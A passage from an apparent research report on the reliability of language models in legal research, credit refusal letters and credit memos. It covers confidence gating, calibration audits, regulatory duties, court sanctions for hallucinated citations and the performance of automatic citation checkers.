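where *k* is the number of needless reviews that would do as much harm as one wrong citation. Per 100 questions, Gemini alone costs 18.4*k* + 3.0 and the gate costs 9.4*k* + 12.7. The gate removes 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 reviews, so it pays once *k* exceeds 9.7 / 9.0, or about 1.1.

| Policy | Cost at *k* = 1 | Cost at *k* = 5 | Cost at *k* = 10 |
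|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
| Gemini with the agreement gate | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |
| A person reviews every question | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the scoring. About 68.6% of the questions had a right holding, so reviewing every question causes about 68.6 needless reviews per 100 and, if the reviewer makes no mistakes, no wrong citations. When *k* is above about 6, reviewing everything has a lower total penalty than the agreement gate.

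At *k* = 5, Demir found that the best policy for every pair tested combined a decision model with a generative model. At *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person. Wrong citations fell to about 2% or less, but the system saved much less work. Demir knows of no measurement of *k* for legal research and uses these values only as illustrations. A wrong citation in a court filing can lead to sanctions, while a needless review takes some time, so *k* could well be above 10 for many filings.

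### How far the results carry over

Demir chose to leave the right holding out of 31% of the questions. In practice the share could be much lower or higher, and that would change how the models compare. If 50 of 1,000 questions lacked a right holding, the measured rates imply that Jev would pick a wrong one in 15 of those 50 and Gemini in 19. Jev would also abstain needlessly on about 249 of the other 950, and Gemini on about 40.

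The gate's break-even point would also rise, because there would be fewer wrong picks to catch and more right answers to delay. The published totals don't separate the gate's remaining errors by whether the question had a right holding, so if 5% of questions lacked one, the break-even *k* could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 9.

Most of the generative models were their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, and those with a reasoning setting ran at the lowest level above none. Stronger models may do better. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that on medical questions whose right answer was "none of the above", GPT-6 Sol, allowed more reasoning, chose that option 73.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for Jev.

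Demir also used a single prompt for each type of model and asked the generative models only for an answer. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna gave both an answer and its confidence, which averaged 91% on its wrong picks when no holding was right. Withholding answers with stated confidence below 90% still reduced those picks about as much as a veto by a decision model did. A second model may therefore be unnecessary, though either method needs a calibration set.

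Memorisation probably does not explain the results. Gemini picked the right holding from the case citation alone 74.4% of the time, but replacing all names and citations with invented ones lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.5–5.7 points. A larger gap between the test and legal work is that Demir tested missing holdings but not overruled cases or cases from the wrong court, which caused many of the errors that Magesh and colleagues found in commercial tools.

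### Audits of Jev's confidence

Several groups tested Jev's probabilities within weeks of its release, and some of the results were good. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that the probabilities were well calibrated when Jev chose from a list, and that accuracy rose steadily as the researchers withheld the least confident answers. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), Jev made 5 errors among 862 English answers with a confidence of at least 0.97, which is consistent with that confidence.

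In October, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) found more problems in *TypedBench*, using questions whose answers follow from a written rule. One question asked what priority a customer's complaint should have. Jev's accuracy varied by 24 points depending on how the rule was worded. When they removed a fact so that two priority levels fitted equally well, Jev still gave the level it rated most likely an average probability of 0.89. When they removed the right option and offered "none of the above", Jev chose that answer only about half the time.

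On most of their questions Jev was underconfident, which can also cause bad decisions. In a test on 500 emails, about half of them phishing, a missed attack counted as much as 20 false alarms. Flagging an email is then worthwhile if the probability *p* that it is phishing satisfies 20*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a probability above 4.8%, so the rule flagged 498 of the 500. A law firm that calculated a threshold from its own *k*, instead of choosing it on a calibration set, could go wrong in the same way.

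Demir cites another October audit, *Beyond Answer Confidence*, which found that Jev's confidence can stay high even when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer. Giving Jev an explicit option to hand a question to a stronger model helps little. In *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), Jev used that option on only 3 of its 40 errors on real tasks. Withholding the same share of answers, starting with the least confident, made the remaining answers more accurate than the option did.

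### The same test in medicine

In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 23 models, including two versions of Jev. They replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 clinical questions. Accuracy fell for 21 of the models. The newer Jev's accuracy fell from 77.7% to 66.3%, and it chose "none of the above" for only 71.0% of even the questions it had first answered correctly.

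In a separate test, they left the right answers in place and added an option to abstain. Jev abstained on 4.4% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was only 0.5 points higher than its original accuracy on all questions.

The older Jev gave 1,819 answers a probability of 1.00, and 102 of them were wrong. Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 up, but if those probabilities were calibrated, we would expect about nine errors at most. The good English result above came from a different task, so a hospital or law firm cannot assume that it applies to its own questions.

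Models are also worse at rejecting wrong options when those options are plausible. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions on lists with no right option. When the options were random, the models chose "none of the above" 93–100% of the time. On human rights cases where the listed articles were plausible but the right answer was that none had been violated, Jev chose it 37% of the time, d1 7% and GPT-6 Luna Decisions 17%. A search tool returns the closest matches it can find, so its wrong results will usually be plausible.

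Du and colleagues got a better confidence score from Jev by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option and rescaling the "yes" probabilities to add up to 1. Among answers that scored at least 0.90, accuracy rose from about 80% to between 90% and 97%, depending on the version. Much of the gain came from keeping only 19–25% of answers instead of 40–42%. When they kept the most confident quarter under both methods, the new score raised accuracy by at most about 2.5 points. For D3-27B, an open model with the highest overall accuracy in the study, the same change made the selected answers less accurate.

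## Letters that give reasons for refusing credit

In the test on court decisions, models often chose a plausible wrong holding when the right one was missing. A similar problem arises when a language model writes to refused loan applicants, because an applicant's file usually contains several facts that could explain the refusal but may not record which of them led to it.

### The duty to give specific reasons

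Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in US lending. Its rule on notices is 12 CFR 1002.9, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official commentary. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses a consumer, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Under paragraph (b)(2), it can't simply cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score. America's Credit Unions reminds its members of this in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

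CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons in a letter to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system to make the decision, the letter may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every principal one. The lender has to name the real factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even when its relevance isn't obvious. It does not have to explain how the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

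Accurate reasons matter partly because the Act prohibits discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that if the reasons did not have to be accurate, a lender could give an innocuous one for a refusal based on a protected characteristic.

The CFPB issued two circulars on how this duty applies to automated decisions, Circular 2022-03 on complex algorithms and Circular 2023-03 on the proper use of the regulation's sample forms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau held that a lender could not excuse a violation by saying its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 documents by the count of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). This removed the bureau's explicit warning about opaque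 models, although NCLC explains how lawyers can still use withdrawn documents in court. The regulation and its commentary did not change, so a lender that uses an algorithm must still give the applicant the actual reasons.

### A late payment that did not cause the refusal

Suppose a lender scores applicants on four factors, adds up the points and refuses anyone below 175. One applicant gets 139. The commentary accepts several ways of finding the reasons, and one is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. These figures are invented:

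| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 15 | 55 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| Payment history | 54 | 56 | 2 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 31 | −9 |
| Total | 139 | 178 | 39 |

The principal reason for the refusal is debt relative to income. The applicant earns $4,000 a month and has debt payments of $2,200. With an average score on that factor, the total would have been 179, and the lender would have approved the loan. The applicant also paid one credit card bill late, in March 2026. With no late payments, the score for payment record would have been 60 instead of 54, but the total would have been only 145, and the lender would still have refused the loan.

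The lender now gives a language model the application and the credit report and asks it to write the letter. The model writes that the lender refused the loan because of the late payment in March 2026.

The usual controls would probably miss this error. The late payment is real, and the cited line of the credit report records it. Late payments are a common reason for refusing credit, so ten repeated attempts might all name this one, which would produce a high confidence score. An automated judge that checked each fact against the file would find nothing wrong. But the letter is false because it misstates why the lender refused, which the file doesn't record. An applicant who believed it might leave the debts as they were and be refused again.

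Searching more of the applicant's documents would not help, and some of them would make the error more likely. Lenders that use a credit score often have to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it. This list is easily mistaken for the reasons for refusal, but it explains only the score, and the lender may have refused the loan for some other reason. The commentary specifically warns that the list does not satisfy Regulation B.

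### How well models guess the reason

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, measured how often language models correctly guess which facts contributed most to a scoring model's prediction. They trained two scoring models, a logistic regression and XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. The training data were 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub, with 24 facts about each loan and borrower. For 500 loans, they calculated which facts had contributed most to each prediction. They then gave three language models the loan's data, its outcome and the predicted chance of default, and asked for the four most important facts. The table gives the average share of the true top four that each language model named, with no examples in the prompt and with two.

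| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Two examples | XGBoost, no examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 facts at random would match 17% of the reasons on average. Without examples, the language models did worse than that in three of the six cases and only a little better in the others. Examples helped most with the logistic regression, probably because it weighs each fact the same way for every borrower. Even in the best result, about half of the four reasons were wrong.

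LendingClub had made all of the loans, so these were not refusal letters, and the scoring models predicted that half of the 500 borrowers would repay. Newer language models may also guess better, but they would still be guessing, because the applicant's file does not contain the weights that a particular lender's model gives to debt or late payments.

When the prompt included the scoring model's own ranking, the language models made only one mistake in copying it in 3,000 runs. Claude wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" where the ranking had "Past 2 Years". However, the task was only to return a list of names, and writing a letter gives a model more opportunities for error.

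### Giving the writer the reasons

A safer system selects the reasons before any language model is involved. The scoring software picks the principal factors by a fixed method and stores them as *reason codes*, along with the version of the scoring model that produced them. The language model receives these codes, but not the applicant's file, and writes the letter. A program then compares the reasons in the letter with the stored codes.

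Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, show why a language model's explanation needs to be compared with the factors behind the prediction. They gave a language model the four main factors behind a prediction and marked whether each raised or lowered the risk. The applicant was a renter who wanted to borrow $92,000, a full year's income, for a business venture. The scoring model predicted a 94% chance of default, mainly because of the size of the loan. The language model's explanation omitted the size of the loan and attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and venture plans, all of which had lowered the predicted risk.

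Age was not one of the four factors, but it was in the applicant's profile, which Pratama and Tseng had also put in the prompt. This is a good reason to withhold the profile from the model that writes the letter. They suspect that the model drew on general assumptions about credit, such as that young borrowers and new ventures are risky.

This was a single case, and the model, Phi-2, has only 2.7 billion parameters, so it doesn't give an error rate for the systems a bank would use now. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) prints a letter by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, to an applicant who wanted 48 months to repay. Every value, direction and ranking in the letter matched the scoring model's, which shows that a stronger model can write an accurate letter, but one example doesn't establish an error rate either.

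Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks. Every factor in the letter must be on the list that the writer received, each must have the right direction, and the letter must include the biggest factor on the list. If any check fails, the system sends a fixed template instead. The letter about the late payment would fail the first and third checks, because payment history is not among the principal reasons and the letter omits debt relative to income.

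A program has to work out which factor each sentence refers to before it can run these checks, and it can get this wrong when the letter is free text. Regulation B accepts a short phrase as a reason, so a lender can avoid this problem by writing one approved phrase for each reason code and having ordinary software insert it, while the language model drafts the rest of the letter. For many lenders, a template containing these phrases may be enough without a language model.

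### When the reason codes are wrong

A letter can match its reason codes and still be false if the codes come from the wrong part of the process. Many lenders combine a scoring model with human review. If an applicant passes the scoring model and an underwriter then refuses the loan, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the underwriter's review. If the score neither passes nor fails the applicant and the underwriter refuses after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. Some lenders automatically refuse applicants because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and must then disclose that fact. The system therefore has to record who or what made the decision as well as the scores.

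It is also harder to find the reasons for a complex model's decision than for a points system. The most common method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the factors so that

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j$$

where *f*(*x*) is the model's output for the applicant, φ<sub>0</sub> is its average output over a comparison group and φ<sub>j</sub> is the contribution of factor *j*. For a system that simply adds up points, each contribution equals the applicant's points on that factor minus the group's average. If the group is all applicants, this is another of the methods that the commentary accepts. In a more complex model, the effect of one factor depends on the others. A $92,000 loan is riskier for someone who earns $92,000 than for someone who earns $500,000, and there is no single correct way to divide that risk between the loan and the income.

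Different methods therefore give different reasons. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to the scoring model's behaviour around one applicant. Over their whole sample, the two methods shared eight of their top ten factors but ranked them quite differently, and LIME's top factor was eleventh under SHAP. Most letters give at most four reasons, so the reasons an applicant receives could depend on which method the lender picked.

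In Pratama and Tseng's scoring model, SHAP ranked a past default sixteenth of 17 factors, although past defaults clearly mattered. The model relied instead on a loan grade that already took them into account. A letter that followed the SHAP ranking might mention the grade and leave out the default. They write that such a letter may be accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision. "Loan grade" may also be too vague to count as a specific reason, since it comes close to citing the lender's internal standards.

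### Credit memos drafted from financial statements

Banks also use language models to draft credit memos, which summarise a borrower's finances to help the bank decide whether to lend. For these memos, the source documents do contain the answer, or at least the figures needed to calculate it. The typical errors are taking a figure from the wrong year, misreading its unit, or combining the right figures incorrectly.

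An invented company has operating income of $2.8 million and depreciation of $0.8 million in 2025. Its loan agreement requires payments of €2.5 million a year, of which €1.0 million is interest. At $1.20 to the euro, it has $3.6 million available for payments of $3.0 million, a coverage ratio of 1.20. The bank requires at least 1.25. The company's 2025 accounts also show 2024 figures for comparison, with operating income of $4.0 million and the same depreciation.

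| Version | Calculation ($ million unless marked) | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.6 / 3.0 | 1.20 |
| Wrong period: 2024 income | 4.8 / 3.0 | 1.60 |
| Wrong unit: euros read as dollars | 3.6 / €2.5 | 1.44 |
| Wrong calculation: interest only | 3.6 / 1.2 | 3.00 |

Each error makes a failing borrower appear to pass. Yet the retriever found the right document for every input, and a reviewer who clicks the citation will see the number on the page. Retrieval can even cause such errors if the system splits a table, as happened with the dental guideline, because a row of figures may be separated from the heading that gives the year, the currency or the words "in thousands".

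It helps to have the language model extract each figure with its label, year and unit, and then have ordinary software do the arithmetic, blocking any calculation that combines mismatched figures. Someone still has to catch extraction errors, such as a 2024 figure labelled 2025, by comparing each figure with the original page.

Early tests found high error rates on questions about financial documents. FinanceBench, which Islam, Kannappan and colleagues published in 2023, contains 10,231 questions about public companies. The researchers checked by hand how 16 combinations of model and set-up answered 150 of them. GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval answered incorrectly or refused to answer 81% of the time. In 2025, Vals AI tested models on 537 financial research questions written by experts, with access to web search and company filings. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly. Models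 have improved a great deal since then, so neither figure is a fair estimate of how a current product would perform.

### What bank supervisors expect

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. It was the main US guidance on validating banks' models until they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance, summarised in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), still describes validation as testing whether a model's design is sound and comparing its results with actual outcomes. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

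The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that follows fixed rules. In the letter system described above, it therefore covers the scoring model but not the language model that writes the letter or a rule-based program that checks it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks still have to manage those parts under the general expectations for risk management.

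The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The framework is about AI in general, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. It covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative systems and agents. The OCC (2026) advises that uses with more serious consequences may need more human oversight and more independent validation. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable requirements and leaves banks' existing legal duties unchanged.

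State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for AI examinations in September, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

The advocacy group Better Markets argues that the OCC's framework fails to address AI models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants applicants guaranteed an explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and wants independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already gives refused applicants a right to the reasons, whatever technology the lender uses. Audits would add more than the guarantee, because auditors could check whether the reasons in the letters are the real ones.

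### The EU's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, as the leasing federation Leaseurope notes. The obligations for such systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

A scoring model for consumer loans clearly falls into this category. A tool that drafts memos about companies probably does not, because companies are not natural persons. It is less clear whether a language model that only words the refusal letter belongs, since it does not evaluate anyone, although the letter may be the only output of the system that the applicant sees.

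## Whether human reviewers catch the remaining errors

Banks, hospitals and law firms usually make a person responsible for catching the errors that retrieval, thresholds and automatic checks let through. An underwriter reads the credit memo, a doctor reads the chatbot's recommendation, and a lawyer signs the brief. The benefit depends on how carefully they read. Courts have the fullest record of what reviewers miss, because opposing lawyers and judges read a brief after a lawyer has signed it and have good reason to look for mistakes.

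In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. Demir counted 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November.

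In 933 of the October matters (42%), someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a civil suit in a New York federal court, shows how such errors can arise. The court's order of 2 October 2026 dealt with filings by someone who admitted relying on Westlaw's AI for legal propositions and never checking them. The tool searches real cases, so confirming that a cited case exists would not have been enough. An earlier Westlaw tool gave false or misgrounded answers to a third of the questions Magesh and colleagues asked it.

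Most filings with hallucinations came from general chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court*, an article from the federal bar association NDNY-FCBA, lists Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's CoCounsel as also involved, to a lesser extent. The difference does not show that the legal products are safer, because far more people may be using chatbots.

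### Why the count gives no error rate

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, lists matters in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. He notes that the total number of fake citations must be larger. A false citation enters the database only if someone notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. His coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to get.

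Calculating an error rate also requires the number of filings that people prepared with AI, which nobody records. Suppose courts identify 100 bad filings prepared with AI. If people prepared 1,000 filings with AI and the courts caught every bad one, the error rate is 10%. If people prepared 100,000 and the courts caught one bad filing in ten, the error rate is 1%, but 900 bad filings went unnoticed.

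The trend is also hard to interpret. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes the number of filings with made-up citations as growing steadily, but its chart shows a cumulative total, which can't fall. Robert reports that the quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. Both descriptions can be true, because the 2026 total is still higher than the total for all earlier years combined.

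Charlotin credits better models and tools for the decline, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. His explanation is plausible, but the count would also fall if errors became harder to notice or if judges stopped writing about them. A search can expose a made-up case, but someone has to read a real case to find that it was misdescribed, so the 42% probably understates how common misdescription is among bad filings.

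Other trackers use different rules, so their counts are not comparable. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

The database cannot measure how well reviewers catch errors either, because it leaves out errors that lawyers corrected before filing and errors that no one has found. In nearly every entry, the person who filed the document missed the error or never checked for it, and a later reader found it.

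Scientific papers allow a fuller count of errors because a program can look up every reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in 2025 alone. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them. Moderators and journal reviewers may not have intended to check every reference, but authors or readers who assumed that someone had would have been wrong.

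### How lawyers come to skip the check

Some lawyers know that AI tools invent citations and still do not check for them. In *Kaur v. Desso* (2025), a case in northern New York, a lawyer named Desmarais admitted that he knew of the risk. He had lost three working days to a respiratory infection, and his client seemed about to be deported. He filed the brief without checking it or asking another lawyer to help.

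A second lawyer on a case may not check the first one's work. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers had violated conduct rules over a brief with false authorities. The local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute, took responsibility for its errors, and the judge sanctioned only the other two, at $3,000.

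Supervisors may also misunderstand what they are supervising. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a case over an alleged house collapse in which a junior lawyer apparently used AI, did not check the result and then denied using AI. The senior lawyer believed that the firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw. Law360's *'Mortified' Atty Takes Blame For Fake Quotes In Taco TM Fight* reports another case, in which a Connecticut lawyer had a process for verifying AI-assisted work but told the judge that it had fallen far short.

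Lawyers do not always check their work carefully, even after being caught with false citations. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes lawyers whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. Katherine Polk Failla, a federal judge in New York, wrote in an opinion that when she ordered a lawyer to explain a brief "peppered with false citations", his response also appeared to be AI-generated.

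The check failed in all of these cases, so they cannot show how often busy lawyers check properly. They do show that a firm has to confirm the review took place, not just name a reviewer.

People without lawyers have more trouble checking a model's output. In April 2026 one tracker listed 1,345 incidents, involving 803 people representing themselves, 509 lawyers and 16 judges, according to Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*. They interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States. The interviewees wanted mandatory human verification, but one could not afford Westlaw and relied on a free database from the state bar. In Canada, a free public database covers judgments from all courts, and one tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

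### Professional duties and proposed rules

American lawyers already have a duty to check their filings. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a court paper to make a reasonable inquiry first. In SDNY's *Use of Generative AI*, a federal judge in New York interprets this as a duty to check the accuracy of every cited source, whether or not the signer has a lawyer. In Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association also tells lawyers to verify all AI output, as Cheong and colleagues note.

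Some courts now ask lawyers for a separate statement on generative AI use. One set of motion rules, published by New York Courts, requires a lawyer to certify either that nobody used generative AI or that someone reviewed all the generated text, including citations, quotations and legal analysis.

The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and the proposal had not been adopted when Demir described it in October. On 26 June 2026, the Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a change to another state's court rules that requires verification that authorities in filings "exist and are accurately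 cited".

The wording matters for errors like those in *Mercante*, because a duty to cite accurately would cover a real case cited for the wrong point, but a duty to confirm that the case exists would not. It is less clear whether a misread holding counts as "fabricated" under the Texas text.

These rules make it harder for lawyers to plead ignorance and give courts a clearer basis for penalties, but none of them gives lawyers more time or better access to cases. Penalties can already be severe. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case by ruling against the offending lawyer's side, and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an award of more than $85,000 in a Florida case. It also counts more than 220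 federal cases in the first three months of 2026, so the threat of sanctions had not stopped the problem by then.

### A randomised trial with law students

Unlike court records, which include only work that went wrong, a randomised trial can compare all participants' work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned upper-level law students to complete six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with no AI. The tools were Vincent AI, a vLex legal research product that uses retrieval, and o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model. The tasks included analysing a complaint and drafting a persuasive letter.

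Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work and raised productivity by a statistically significant 50–130% in five of the six tasks. Students who used o1-preview produced the deepest analysis.

According to an earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, o1-preview led to some hallucinations in the students' work, while students using Vincent AI produced roughly as many as those without AI. It also gives somewhat different productivity gains, up to 115% for Vincent AI and 140% for o1-preview.

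The hallucinations were in the students' finished work, so whatever checking the students did had missed them. The false statements in the o1-preview group are therefore direct evidence that trained readers can improve their work with a model and still pass on its errors. The result for Vincent AI is encouraging but harder to interpret, because either the tool made few errors or it made more and the students removed them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require planting known errors in the tool's answers and counting how many the students corrected.

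The trial tested Vincent AI and o1-preview, which both date from 2024. Its participants were students, and practising lawyers may check differently because they know more law but have less time and face sanctions. vLex and OpenAI provided the tools for free but did not fund the trial.

Experts can also disagree about what counts as an error, even when their only task is to find them. In the German study of oral cancer questions, the surgeons' scores shifted between rounds. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch false advice can't assume they would all flag the same statements.

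### Why a linked citation can lower a reader's guard

Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice without the scrutiny it needs. One cause is that checking usually finds no errors. If 95% of a tool's citations support its claims, a lawyer who opens 13 of them has about an even chance of finding no error. The lawyer could naturally conclude that the tool is reliable and open fewer next time. A better tool makes each check less likely to find a mistake, so it may also weaken the habit of checking.

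The errors that get past retrieval and a confidence threshold are also hard for reviewers to spot, because they tend to be confident and to cite real documents. A link shows that the source exists, which can lead readers to assume that it supports the claim. Those who click may stop at the first matching detail. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives an example in which an AI summary stated that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony contained that figure but did not mention life insurance, so a reader who looked only for the number would have accepted the sentence.

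Links help because they make checking faster, but it is unclear whether readers use them to find errors. Farzi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text significantly increased legal experts' trust in summaries and reduced their editing time. Both results are good if the summaries were accurate, but they would also occur if readers trusted false summaries and spent less time editing them. Neither result therefore shows that highlighting helps people catch errors.

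Farzi and colleagues built a prototype that points reviewers to possible errors in summaries of depositions (transcripts of sworn testimony, often hundreds of pages long). It extracts the key facts from a deposition and flags those the summary omits, which a reader who checks only the summary's sentences would miss. It also flags citations that do not fully support a claim, such as the one in the insurance example, so the reader has a specific doubt to check instead of a whole page of testimony. However, language models produce the flags, so they can be wrong too, and the prototype is a demonstration that has not been tested on users.

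Showing a confidence score could direct attention in the same way, but only if low scores tend to mark the errors. In Demir's pilot, GPT-6 Luna gave high confidence scores to its wrong picks, and a lawyer who saw such a score beside a citation would have less reason to check it. Showing where two models disagree may be more useful, because it marks the answers in doubt without suggesting that the others are safe to skip.

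### What automatic citation checkers catch

Software can do part of the checking, and the amount of checking may be increasing. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 case citations and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. They did not count real cases cited for the wrong point.

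About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors are independent, a document with 20 citations has about a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher rate. Newer models also tend to cite more cases per document and to cite less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

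The newest model in this comparison dates from late 2025, so the result is consistent with Charlotin's view that better tools reduced the number of cases during 2026. But it shows that a newer model can be worse on this measure, so a firm should not assume that an upgrade reduces its need to check.

To test automatic checkers, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had these chatbots, and put errors into half of them. They added 300 statements of holdings written by language models, most of them false. The errors included nonexistent cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. The models then had to find the errors, in most set-ups by searching legal databases and the web. These are some of the results on the 390 test items:

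| Checker | Share of errors caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, which explains some of that weakness. GPT-5 also ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of the test items, and it might have caught more errors with a higher limit.

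Many false alarms arose because a direct lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, did not find the cited case. This happened with 132 correct citations in the test set. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often looked elsewhere before deciding. A few flags counted as false alarms were useful, since the checker found more than ten citation mistakes that human authors had made in the original briefs.

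Real briefs should contain a smaller share of errors than this dataset, where about a quarter of the citations were wrong, so a larger share of the flagged citations would be false alarms. The published totals imply roughly 40 false alarms per 100 sound citations for GPT-5 with search and 6 for Claude Code. In a brief with 50 citations, two of them wrong, GPT-5 would catch 1.7 errors on average and raise about 19 false alarms. Claude Code would catch 1.3 and raise about 3.

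A lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would read about 21 of the 50 with GPT-5 and about 4 with Claude Code. The shorter list saves more time but misses more errors, and after many false alarms the lawyer may start to dismiss flags. Liu and colleagues warn that planted errors may differ from those in real filings, and that their short excerpts are easier to check than a full brief, which can contain more than 1,000 citations.

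## Measuring the remaining error before deployment

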